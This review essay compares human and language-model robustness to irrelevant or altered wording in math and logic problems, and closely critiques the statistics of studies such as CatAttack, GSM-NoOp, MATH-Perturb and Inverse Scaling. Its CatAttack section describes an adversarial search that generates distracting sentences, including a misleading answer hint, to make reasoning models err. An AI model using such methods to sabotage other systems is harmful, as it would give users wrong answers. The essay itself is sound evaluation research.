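Mattarella-Micke and Beilock (2010) tested whether an irrelevant number does more harm when a story connects it with the main character. They gave adults word problems. In one example, Alexis, an architect, picks up 16 sketches and takes the elevator 7 floors. Each floor is 9 feet tall, and the solver must find how many feet she traveled. The answer is 7 × 9 = 63. The number of sketches can mislead people because 16 is also 7 + 9, and people sometimes confuse sums with products.

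In other versions, Alexis set the sketches aside instead of picking them up, or had 15 of them. People made more multiplication errors when the irrelevant number was the sum and the character was holding the objects. The proposed explanation was that readers keep better track of objects close to the main character, so the wrong answer comes to mind more easily.

The evidence was thin, with samples of 38 and 21 people. The researchers also used different stories in different conditions, so some stories may have been harder. *When Does the Story Matter?* (Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues, 2021) fixed both problems by rotating the stories across conditions and testing 205 people in one study and 359 in another. Neither study found that the connection with the main character mattered. Most errors came from faulty calculation or the wrong operation, whichever version people had read.

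In between, Jarosz and Jaeger (2019) ran three studies and also didn't find the multiplication effect. They did find more errors on division problems when the character put something down, perhaps because "put down" suggests subtraction, but Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues didn't find this effect.

These failures don't show that adults can ignore irrelevant sentences, because the studies compared types of distractor and had no version of the story without one. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also excluded 40 people from their first study for solving fewer than half of the problems, and weak solvers may be the most easily distracted. The results suggest that once people have set an irrelevant sentence aside, its exact wording has little effect on them. Models may differ, since some did worse on GSM-IC when the distractor mentioned a person connected with the story, but that is a larger change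 than swapping "picked up" for "set aside".

### Math students against GPT-4

*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel, 2024) comes closest to directly testing people and models on altered math problems. It uses 25 problems in combinatorics (counting arrangements), each written in five versions. One problem asks how many ways three girls can divide nine pearls they have found. The version with a distractor adds that the girls are professional divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes.

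The participants were 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 with experience in math competitions. Each student attempted all 25 problems but saw only one version of each. The researchers gave every version to GPT-4 Turbo five times. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Version | Students | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook wording | 78 | 82 |
| Formal mathematical wording | 63 | 94 |
| Irrelevant information added | 64 | 77 |
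| Different, usually larger numbers | 70 | 67 |
| Retold as a longer story | 74 | 70 |

Nikolaiev and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that the changes significantly affected GPT-4 but not the students. With irrelevant information, the students lost 14 points and GPT-4 lost 5. Neither drop was statistically significant, though with only 25 problems, an effect of that size is easy to miss. GPT-4's only significant differences were between the formal version, on which it did unusually well, and other versions. None of the altered versions was significantly harder for it than the textbook wording.

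The student scores also leave out the weakest participants, because the researchers counted only the best five students in each of the five groups of seven. This is reasonable for estimating what good students can do, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how easily students in general are distracted.

The formal wording may not be equivalent to the textbook wording either. In the formal version of the pearl problem, someone draws a ball nine times from an urn with three numbered balls, putting it back each time, and the question is how many "distinct sets of balls" there are. The official answer is 55, the same as for the pearls, and none of the students got it. The question is badly worded, because a set in ordinary mathematical usage ignores repetitions, which would make the answer 7. GPT-4 gave 55 all five times, in line with the intended reading, perhaps because its training data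 included many similar exercises.

In another problem, a knight travels between towns. Three roads lead to the town where he collects his horse, and five lead from there to the next, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 routes. The story version also mentions a choice of seven horses. All five students whose answers were counted ignored the horses. GPT-4 multiplied by 7 and answered 105, and it failed on every attempt. The distractor clearly misled the model and not the students, but this is one problem out of 25.

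### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

People also reason differently about the same logical form depending on what it is about. Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, give two arguments as an example:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
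- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers in the second sentence might not include any students. People often accept the first anyway because its conclusion is believable, but they are much less likely to accept the second. In an older experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

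Changing "write essays" to "are professors" is therefore a surface perturbation. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one, and both were especially prone to accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. On much easier questions, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group.

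The match was worse on the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but far more add the 3 than the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

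Realistic rules helped both people and models, but the larger models generally solved more of these problems than people did and made different mistakes. Even university mathematicians solve fewer than half of the versions with arbitrary rules, so poor performance on an unfamiliar version of a problem doesn't show that a solver cannot reason.

### Allowing people to reread

Whether people outperform models can depend on the conditions under which people take the test. An earlier study concluded that people understand simple statements better than models do. Its items were short but confusing. In one, Cleo kissed Alice, Alice was kissed by Mary, and Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary. The question is whether Mary was kissed, and the expected answer is no.

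Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave these items to 120 people. Half saw the statement and the question together and could reread them. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. Accuracy was 85.2% in the first group and 73.0% in the second.

This difference reversed some of the results. People who could reread beat all six models from the earlier study, including GPT-4, while those who could not reread lost to GPT-4 and to Falcon-180B, an open model. Two reasoning-trained models that Rakshit and colleagues added, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat people in both conditions.

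Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison without rereading because people usually take in language once, in order, and go back only when they don't understand it. This argument is reasonable for ordinary comprehension, but allowing rereading is fairer for math and logic problems, since a model can draw on the whole problem while it writes its answer and a person taking a math test can always look at the question again. The 12-point gap also shows that memory limits can cause people to make many errors that have nothing to do with their ability to reason.

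The grading standard also mattered. Rakshit and colleagues asked other people to judge 840 of the models' longer answers from the earlier study. In 191 cases, at least 80% of the judges accepted an answer that the original researchers had marked wrong, and in 54 cases, at least 80% rejected an answer that the researchers had marked right.

### How similar are the failures?

The question of whether models fail like people combines three questions that have different answers.

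To some extent, the same items cause errors in people and models. Lampinen and colleagues compared the two item by item, after accounting for whether the content helped or hurt. Arguments that people found harder also tended to be harder for models, but the published statistics correspond to a correlation of only about 0.26, and about 0.12 for the easier questions. In the study by Rakshit and colleagues, people made more errors on items about actions that are usually mutual, such as kissing and hugging, and so did the two weakest models. Both apparently assumed that someone who kisses Mary gets kissed back. But on the problems about the knight's seven horses and the urn with three balls, either people or models failed completely while the other group had no trouble.

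People and models often make the same kind of error, at least in arithmetic, though their wrong answers differ on the Wason task. In arithmetic problems, children add sheep to goats, adults subtract pencils from pens, and models subtract small kiwis from the total. In each case the solver applies a familiar operation to the available numbers without checking whether the question calls for it. The same wrong answer can have different causes. A child may think that the teacher expects a number, an adult may be hurrying through a survey for 18 cents, and a model may be reproducing a pattern from its training problems.

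The least certain question is whether accuracy drops by the same amount in people and models, because almost all the human figures come from different problems than the model figures. The table lists some of these figures. The scores are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Solvers | Change to the problem | Before | After | Accuracy drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
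| Dutch pupils, one-step problems | irrelevant number added | 48.8 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Adults, pens problem | harder numbers | 90 | 72 | 18 | 2.8 |
| Competition students | irrelevant information added | 78 | 64 | 14 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | irrelevant information added | 82 | 77 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | NoOp clause added | 95 | 78 | 17 | 4.4 |

Only the competition students and GPT-4 Turbo worked on the same problems. The other rows show that people's scores drop by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points, depending on how tempting the wrong answer is, and that this range is as wide as the range for models. They don't show whether people would lose as much as Llama-3.3-70B did on its NoOp problems, or as little as GPT-4 Turbo did on the combinatorics problems with other distractors.

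GSM-IC, GSM-Symbolic, GSM-NoOp and the 12-rule logic problems were all published without human scores, as was CatAttack, a later test that adds unrelated sentences to math problems. Claims that people would be less affected by these changes are therefore guesses, though some are probably right.

Matched human scores are also hard to collect. A person who solves a problem and then its variant will remember the story and perhaps the answer, while a model can solve both with no memory of the first attempt. To deal with carryover from memory, Hickendorff changed the stories slightly and tested the pupils on two days about a week apart, and Nikolaiev and colleagues gave each version to a different group. Both designs need many more participants or problems to measure a small drop precisely. The participants must also be able to solve most of the originals, or their drop will be hard to compare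 with a strong model's. On 20 problems from PISA, an international school test, 15-year-olds had averaged 41%, while o3 solved all of them every time.

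## Unrelated sentences and reasoning-trained models: CatAttack

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) report in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* that adding the irrelevant sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to a math problem more than doubles a model's chance of a wrong answer. They call their method CatAttack, and their headline result is that three such sentences make errors in reasoning-trained models over 300% more likely. However, the underlying error rates are small, and the paper's own table shows almost no effect for the cat sentence. Except where noted, the figures below come from the paper's first version, of March 2025.

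### The search for harmful sentences

Reasoning-trained models are slow and expensive to run, so the researchers did most of their search on DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model from the company that makes DeepSeek-R1. The search had five steps:

1. They sampled 2,000 math problems from several collections, including olympiad questions, and kept the 1,618 that V3 answered correctly.
2. GPT-4o added some text before or after each problem, V3 tried to solve the result, and another model checked the answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o looked at the failed attempts and tried again, up to 20 times. It made V3 fail on 574 problems (35%).
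3. They gave those 574 altered problems to R1, which failed 114 of them (20%).
4. They checked R1's failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves about 55 real failures.
5. From the texts that had worked, they picked three sentences that could follow any problem.

The instructions to GPT-4o allowed completely irrelevant phrases but also included examples of false hints, such as asking for *x* and then suggesting a wrong value for it.

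The 35% success rate is less impressive than it looks because a model can fail an unchanged problem that it solved before. If V3 had a 2.2% chance of error on each attempt, 20 attempts would produce at least one error on about 36% of the problems. The researchers don't report how often V3 fails at least once in 20 attempts at an unchanged problem.

R1 solved the other 80% of the altered problems, but this doesn't show that long reasoning protects it. The search had kept only altered problems that V3 got wrong, and some of those failures were probably due to chance, so V3 might also have solved many of these problems on a second try.

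### The error rates behind the headline

The researchers then added each of the three sentences to 225 new problems sampled from nine sources. They measured errors in R1 and in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The table gives error rates in percent, with the error ratio in brackets. The rates for single sentences are calculated from the published ratios, assuming that the paper numbers the sentences the same way throughout.

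| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| General remark: "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 2.6 (1.7) | 5.5 (1.94) |
| Unrelated fact: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.5 (1.0) | 3.5 (1.24) |
| Misleading hint: "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 3.0 (2.0) | 3.5 (1.24) |
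| Any of the three | 4.5 (3.0) | 8.0 (2.83) |

The headline figure of 300% comes from the last row, where the error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. The rate triples, which is an increase of 200%, not 300%. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* (2025) makes the same mistake, with "a threefold jump" in the text and "300 percent more errors" in a heading. In absolute terms, R1 got three more problems wrong per hundred.

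The cat sentence didn't raise R1's error rate, and it raised the distilled model's by less than one percentage point. Neither figure is close to the doubling that Rajeev and colleagues claim in their abstract.

R1's baseline error rate of 1.5% is hard to interpret. V3 answered 19% of the original 2,000 problems incorrectly, so 1.5% would be remarkably low if it were R1's ordinary error rate on a similar mixture. The baseline may instead include only problems that R1 usually solves but occasionally gets wrong.

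Rajeev and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the smaller model less robust. It made more errors than R1, but its baseline error rate was also higher, and its combined error ratio was slightly lower than R1's. To test this, they would need to compare the model with one of the same size that wasn't trained on R1's answers.

### Three chances to fail

The combined score counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences leads to a wrong answer. The model therefore has three chances to fail, while the baseline seems to give it only one. Suppose the sentences had no effect and every attempt had the baseline chance of failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in three attempts would be

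$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

for R1 and about 8.2% for the distilled model. The published rates are 4.5% and 8.0%, so three completely harmless sentences could have produced both headline ratios.

That calculation probably gives too high a baseline, because errors tend to fall on the same difficult problems. The single-sentence rates for R1 add up to about 7%, yet only 4.5% of problems failed with at least one sentence, so some problems must have failed with more than one. Failures across three attempts at the unchanged problems would overlap in the same way, giving a combined rate below 4.4%. A fair baseline for the combined score therefore lies between 1.5% and 4.4%, and the researchers could have measured it directly by running each unchanged problem three times.

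The single-sentence ratios avoid this difficulty and average about 1.6 for R1 and 1.5 for the distilled model. By that measure, one added sentence raises R1's error rate by a little under one percentage point. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and it reports six runs per prompt in one place and ten in another. An effect of this size on 225 problems could easily be partly due to chance.

### Hints, advice and cats

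Of the three distractor sentences, only the hint about 175 suggests what the answer might be. The suggestion is usually wrong, but a solver who trusts the questioner has some reason to consider it.

R1 openly used the hint in one published example. In a triangle problem, AB is 86, AC is 97, and a circle around A with radius 86 crosses BC at B and a second point, X. BX and CX have whole-number lengths, and the task is to find the length of BC. R1 found the right answer, 61, without the hint. With it, R1 used a wrong formula, ran into contradictions, and then chose 175 because it was the number in the hint. This looks more like deferring too much to the hint than failing to filter out irrelevant text.

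In another example, V3's answer seems to go from wrong to right after the hint. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight, so Bob weighs 160 pounds and Jim 40. The paper gives V3's answer as 171.43 before the hint and 160 after it, so either the paper swapped the two answers or V3 corrected its mistake.

The savings advice has nothing to do with a calculus problem, but it is on topic in a problem about money. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and earns back her investment in 10 months. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which is the revenue she would need if she saved 20% of her profit and used only the rest to pay back the investment:

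$$0.8 \times (4{,}625 - 1{,}500) = 2{,}500$$

V3 apparently treated the advice as a condition, much as other models subtracted Oliver's small kiwis.

Only the cat sentence is irrelevant to every problem. In its published example, someone flips a coin 12 times and the first two flips are heads. The probability of at least 10 heads in total is 7/128, but with the cat sentence added, V3 answered 7/32. That is four times the correct answer, as if V3 had accounted for the first two heads twice. The wrong answer uses nothing from the cat sentence, so this example alone can't show whether the sentence caused the error, though the averages for R1 suggest that it usually doesn't.

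### Longer answers

An added sentence can also make a model write more, which takes more time and money even if the answer is right. Rajeev and colleagues measured how often a model's answer to an altered problem was much longer than its answer to the original. For two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, they report answer lengths but not error rates.

| Model | Over 1.5 times as long | Over twice as long | Over four times as long |
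|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

The paper's introduction says that answers double in length at least 16% of the time even when they stay right. That frequency fits the two DeepSeek models but not o1 or o3-mini. The table doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but far more of R1's answers became long than became wrong, so most of the long answers must have been correct. The hint about 175 had the largest effect on length. In the triangle problem, R1's answer grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420.

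These percentages also lack a control. Reasoning-trained models write answers of different lengths on different runs, so R1 could use 2,000 tokens on one run and 3,000 on the next, 1.5 times as many, without any added sentence. Without a comparison between two runs on the unchanged problem, the table can't show how much of the extra length the sentences caused. However, 15% of the distilled model's answers were over four times as long, which would be a lot for ordinary variation.

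The paper breaks down errors by problem source, but not by answer length. The highest error rate was 2%, for the distilled model on Chinese school problems. The rate was 1% on olympiad problems and 0.5% on GSM8K, and neither model failed on problems from the AMC and AIME contests. So harder problems were not consistently more vulnerable.

Even these differences may come from a few problems. The rates listed for the nine sources are all multiples of 0.5% and add up to 8.0%, the distilled model's combined error rate, so they look like shares of the whole test, with each 0.5% equal to about one problem. On that reading, the most vulnerable source had about four failures and GSM8K had one. The Decoder reports that R1's error rate rose by up to ten times on some sources, but a single failure can produce such a ratio when the baseline is close to zero.

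### Selected sentences and ordinary ones

CatAttack is designed to test whether an attacker can find at least one irrelevant sentence that makes a model fail. The search behind it rejected nearly all candidate sentences, so the effect of those it kept is a poor estimate of what a random sentence would do. It is also a poor guide to how often the ordinary irrelevant text in a user's rambling question does harm.

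The search gives a better idea of how rare harmful text is. GPT-4o used all 20 attempts on each of the 1,044 problems where it failed to fool V3, so V3 correctly solved more than 20,000 altered versions. Fewer than 3% of all attempts made V3 fail, even though GPT-4o was trying to fool it. Some of those successful attempts had also changed the problem's meaning.

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on new problems, where a sentence that had worked only by luck in the search would have no advantage. The single-sentence ratios are therefore reasonable, if noisy, estimates for these three sentences, but they don't measure the effect of the millions of sentences that the search didn't pick.

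To measure the effect of ordinary noise, researchers could draw a few hundred sentences at random from everyday text, add each to many problems, and run the unchanged problems equally often. The average ratio would indicate the risk to ordinary users, and the highest ratios, if confirmed on new problems, would indicate the risk from an attacker. The closest existing evidence is Qu and Gomes's control text, a neutral description without numbers, which lowered the scores of three models, none of them reasoning-trained, by at most one point.

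Rajeev and colleagues also write that humans ignore such sentences when they solve a problem, but they didn't test any people. The claim is probably true for the sentence about cats. It is less obvious for the hint, which could easily make an unsure student doubt a correct answer.

### Later tests

A later version of the paper appeared at COLM 2025, a conference on language models. According to Weights & Biases' summary of that version, *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's*, adding the sentences to 1,000 GSM8K problems made wrong answers up to 700% more likely. The summary doesn't give the baseline error rates. Telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Training on the sentences made some models more robust, but new sentences still caused failures.

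No one appears to have published a replication of CatAttack on 2026 models. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), which tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem has a second version with a "red herring", a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but isn't needed. Each model answered both versions ten times, half of them with a request for an explanation.

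Adding red herrings lowered accuracy by 12.3 ± 5.3 points, from an average of 59% on the clean problems. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, barely changed. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models without a reasoning mode, but they switched between answers, while the others tended to repeat the same wrong one. On average, the models also rated the problems with red herrings as easier than the clean ones.

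The error ratio is about 1.3, less than half of CatAttack's headline ratio for R1, although the drop is four times as large in percentage points. These red herrings are much closer to NoOp clauses than to a fact about cats, and as with those clauses, a careful reader might also think they mattered. The result is good evidence that reasoning-trained models still make mistakes because of text that seems relevant, but it doesn't show that they are vulnerable to text that is plainly irrelevant. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that models can't train on them, and shares them only on request.

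## Reasoning-trained models under longer reasoning, altered problems and scrambled text

CatAttack's sentences caused only a few extra errors in DeepSeek-R1, but they are just one kind of distractor. Researchers have also added long documents to problems, made models reason for longer, edited problems so that the usual method fails, and scrambled the text. Reasoning-trained models handle some of these changes much better than others.

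Reasoning training has reduced fragility if a reasoning-trained model loses less accuracy on altered problems than an ordinary model with similar accuracy on the originals. It may have shifted fragility if the model passes the older grade-school tests but fails after some other kind of change. If an ordinary model fails after the same change, the weakness is an old one that nobody had tested for. The best evidence of a shift would therefore include an ordinary model, or the same model with its reasoning switched off, that does better after that change.

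### Long irrelevant documents

The most striking evidence of a reduction comes from o1-preview. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, gave 13 models questions from the GSM8K test set with four kinds of added text:

- Irrelevant documents, such as Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles. These filled up to 90% of the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. The prompt described them as context that the model might find useful.
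- An odd instruction after the question, such as to add the name of a color before every adjective.
- Harmless story details. In one question, Claire eats a three-egg omelet every morning, and the longer version makes her a fitness enthusiast. Each model wrote these details itself.
- The story details and the odd instruction together.

Here are the accuracy drops in percentage points for five of the models, all from 2024. Only o1-preview is reasoning-trained.

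| Model | Documents | Odd instruction | Story details | Details and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 51.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.9 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 78.6 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 21.4 |

Each experiment used 56 questions, and the models mostly answered each one once, so one question changes a score by 1.8 percentage points. With the documents added, o1-preview got two fewer questions right and GPT-4o got 35 fewer. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the two models are about equally good at the original problems (96% and 95% in Mirzadeh and colleagues' runs). With each of the other three changes, neither model got more than two fewer questions right, so there was little fragility for reasoning to reduce.

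With the documents included, the models on average gave no answer to about 30% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B answered none. One question asked how many apps Travis has on his tablet if he starts with 61, deletes 9 and downloads 18. In the published example of a failure, the model did not address the question and wrote about an American military medal instead. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of a question in a very long text. The length of that text varied between models because their context windows differ in size.

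GSM-NoOp doesn't have this problem because it adds only a clause. There too, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o. But o1-preview is only one model, and OpenAI may have changed more than the reasoning training when building it.

### Longer reasoning about an apple and an orange

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes questions on which longer reasoning sometimes makes models more susceptible to distractors. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors appear in between, either numerical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code that suggest a way of counting.

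They wrote 2,500 questions with each type of distractor and tested nine reasoning-trained models from the first half of 2025. They compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways:

1. They set the length. The prompt gave Claude and the open models a budget of thinking tokens and told them to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the built-in low, medium and high settings.
2. They let the model choose. It answered each question five times with no mention of a budget, and they ranked the five answers from shortest to longest.

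With numerical distractors, the results depended heavily on who had made the model.

| Models | Larger budget | Longer answers among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | less accurate | less accurate |
| OpenAI o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 | near-perfect throughout | still above 92% |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | more accurate | less accurate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no clear trend | much less accurate |

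Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. R1's accuracy fell the most. With five distractors, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

R1's fall in accuracy doesn't show that long reasoning caused the errors. A model that gets confused early may keep checking its work and write more, so the confusion could cause both the errors and the length. Ranking several answers to the same question by length controls for the question's difficulty, but not for this confusion.

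Gema and colleagues tested nine models on 200 "zebra puzzles", logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes such as job and position. When the models chose how long to reason, all nine did worse in their longer answers. Yet larger reasoning budgets generally improved the accuracy of the three Claude models and o3-mini, although Opus 4's gains were uneven. For at least those four models, the longest answers were probably long because the model was struggling.

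The assigned budgets are better evidence of cause and effect, and with those only the Claude models consistently got worse on the numerical distractors. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models in capital letters to use all their thinking tokens, which could have led them to treat a simple question about an apple and an orange as a trick question. The researchers therefore tried a milder prompt, which said that the model didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning when there were several numerical distractors, so the forceful instruction can't be the whole explanation.

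When the models go wrong, they start their written reasoning with the distractors, consider the simple answer along the way, and then go back to the distractors. Like the schoolchildren who add sheep to goats, they seem biased toward using every piece of information in the prompt.

With the Python distractors, OpenAI's models improved as they reasoned for longer, but they still scored below Opus 4, even though Opus 4 had dropped to about 80%. A model can therefore benefit from more reasoning and still be more fragile than another.

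The models also had trouble with questions that resemble famous puzzles. One question mentions a room of people in which there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the question resembles the birthday problem, a standard probability exercise. Under assigned reasoning budgets, o3 did better on such questions when they contained more distractors. Gema and colleagues think the extra text hid the resemblance, so o3 no longer tried a complicated solution. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it because the company doesn't reveal its models' full reasoning.

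The same study reports that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on the older tests GSM8K and GSM-IC (the original set of problems with one irrelevant sentence). The Claude results are therefore the best evidence of a shift. Opus 4 answered almost every counting question correctly without extended reasoning and became less accurate as it reasoned more. The evidence for R1 is weaker because its accuracy fell only when the reasoning length was left to the model. The shift is also modest, since Opus 4 still got most of these rather artificial questions right.

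A similar error appeared in a more realistic task, in which models predicted students' grades from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions became less accurate and depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including eight or sixteen other students and their grades in the prompt prevented this loss of accuracy. Worked examples helped the small models tested on GSM-NoOp much less.

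Lee and colleagues repeated the ranking method in January 2026 on other benchmarks, with and without distractors. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks (BBQ, which tests for social bias, and a set of hard reasoning problems) and more accurate on two others (questions that combine several facts, and customer-service tasks). With distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model. The distractors also made the answers longer. They evidently changed the relationship between length and accuracy, but the same pattern would appear if models write more when they are confused.

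### Edits that break the usual method

A model that ignores distractors could still fail because it has memorized how to solve certain problems. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem. The original method still works on the simple version, which often changes only the numbers, but fails on the hard version, even though the edit is of similar size.

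Here is one of the hard edits, shortened and reworded:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit around a round table, and three presenters are picked at random. How likely is it that they occupy three seats in a row? | 10/120 = 1/12 |
| Hard edit | The three present in a specific order. What is the probability that the first and second presenters were sitting next to each other, and so were the second and third? | 20/720 = 1/36 |

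To solve the original problem, you count groups of three people. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 sit in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three must again sit in a row, but the second presenter must also sit in the middle. That holds for a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning included the requirement that the three sit in a row, but it then answered 1/12, the solution to the original problem. It got the edited problem wrong in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its wrong answers came from this mistake.

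The hard edits change the reasoning a solution needs, so they are not surface perturbations. They also make the problems harder, and even a solver that memorizes nothing would probably do worse on them. The types of error are more informative than the total number because the drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence about memorization.

The simple edits serve as a control. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last two columns give the drops in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

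| Model | Reasoning-trained | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits | Drop, simple | Drop, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | yes | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | −0.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | yes | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 5.4 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 0.4 | 21.1 |
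| GPT-4o | no | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 5.0 | 27.6 |

The reasoning-trained models lost almost no accuracy on the simple edits. This is only weak evidence of another reduction in sensitivity, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also lost almost none, and with 279 problems a drop of 5 points could be chance. On the hard edits, the reasoning-trained models lost fewer points than the ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is between o1-preview, which lost 15 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lost 21, because they did equally well on the original problems. o1-mini had a worse error ratio (3.8) than GPT-4o (1.8), but this measure tends to make strong models look fragile.

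Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on the hard edits and attributed eight (40%) to memorization, compared with five (25%) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few errors, the difference means little, and the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

Some of these errors are also open to interpretation. In one problem, o1-mini had to find the smallest integer $n$ for which

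$$\lfloor n^2/9 \rfloor - \lfloor n/3 \rfloor^2 = 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. It worked out correctly that 10 and 13 both satisfy the equation, and then gave both as its answer. The original problem, which had 4 and 2 in place of 9 and 3, asked for all integer values. The researchers conclude that o1-mini remembered what the original had asked for. It made this mistake in 5 of 20 attempts. But it could also have just lost track of the word "smallest" during a long calculation, as people do in exams. The experiment would need similar problems without a well-known original to tell these explanations apart.

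Putting the original problem and its solution into the prompt gave clearer evidence. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits. With the hard edits, it corrected some errors, but some models also failed problems they had solved without it, and most gained less than 5 points overall. So a familiar solution can mislead a model, at least when it is in the prompt.

These results don't show a shift. On the older tests, the two OpenAI models did well on GSM-Symbolic but not on GSM-NoOp. More importantly, ordinary models did worse than these two on the hard edits. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

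### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) scrambles the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. It uses 13 fixed rules, each of which a computer can reverse exactly to recover the original problem. The illustrations below apply some of the rules to "Elsa has 5 apples."

| Type of change | Rules | Illustration |
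|---|---|---|
| Substitution | put "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replace words with their opposites; wrap words in meaningless symbols | Elsa has not not 5 apples. |
| Mixing in a second problem | alternate the lines, words or characters of two problems | Elsa Oliver has picks 5 44 apples. kiwis. |
| Reversal | reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters in each word | aslE sah 5 .selppa |
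| Grid | write the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in rows or columns that alternate in direction | "Elsa has" on one row and ".selppa 5" on the next |

The prompt explains the rule in plain English, except for the double negatives, which need no explanation. For the opposites and the wrapped words, it also lists what each replacement means. The model has to restore the problem before solving it. The researchers call this trivial for a person with pen and paper. They didn't test any people, but the work looks more tedious than difficult.

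All eight models tested are reasoning-trained. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the 13 rules and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did far worse. Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost 47% and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Openness itself probably doesn't explain the gap, since the open models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters and the closed ones are their makers' flagship products.

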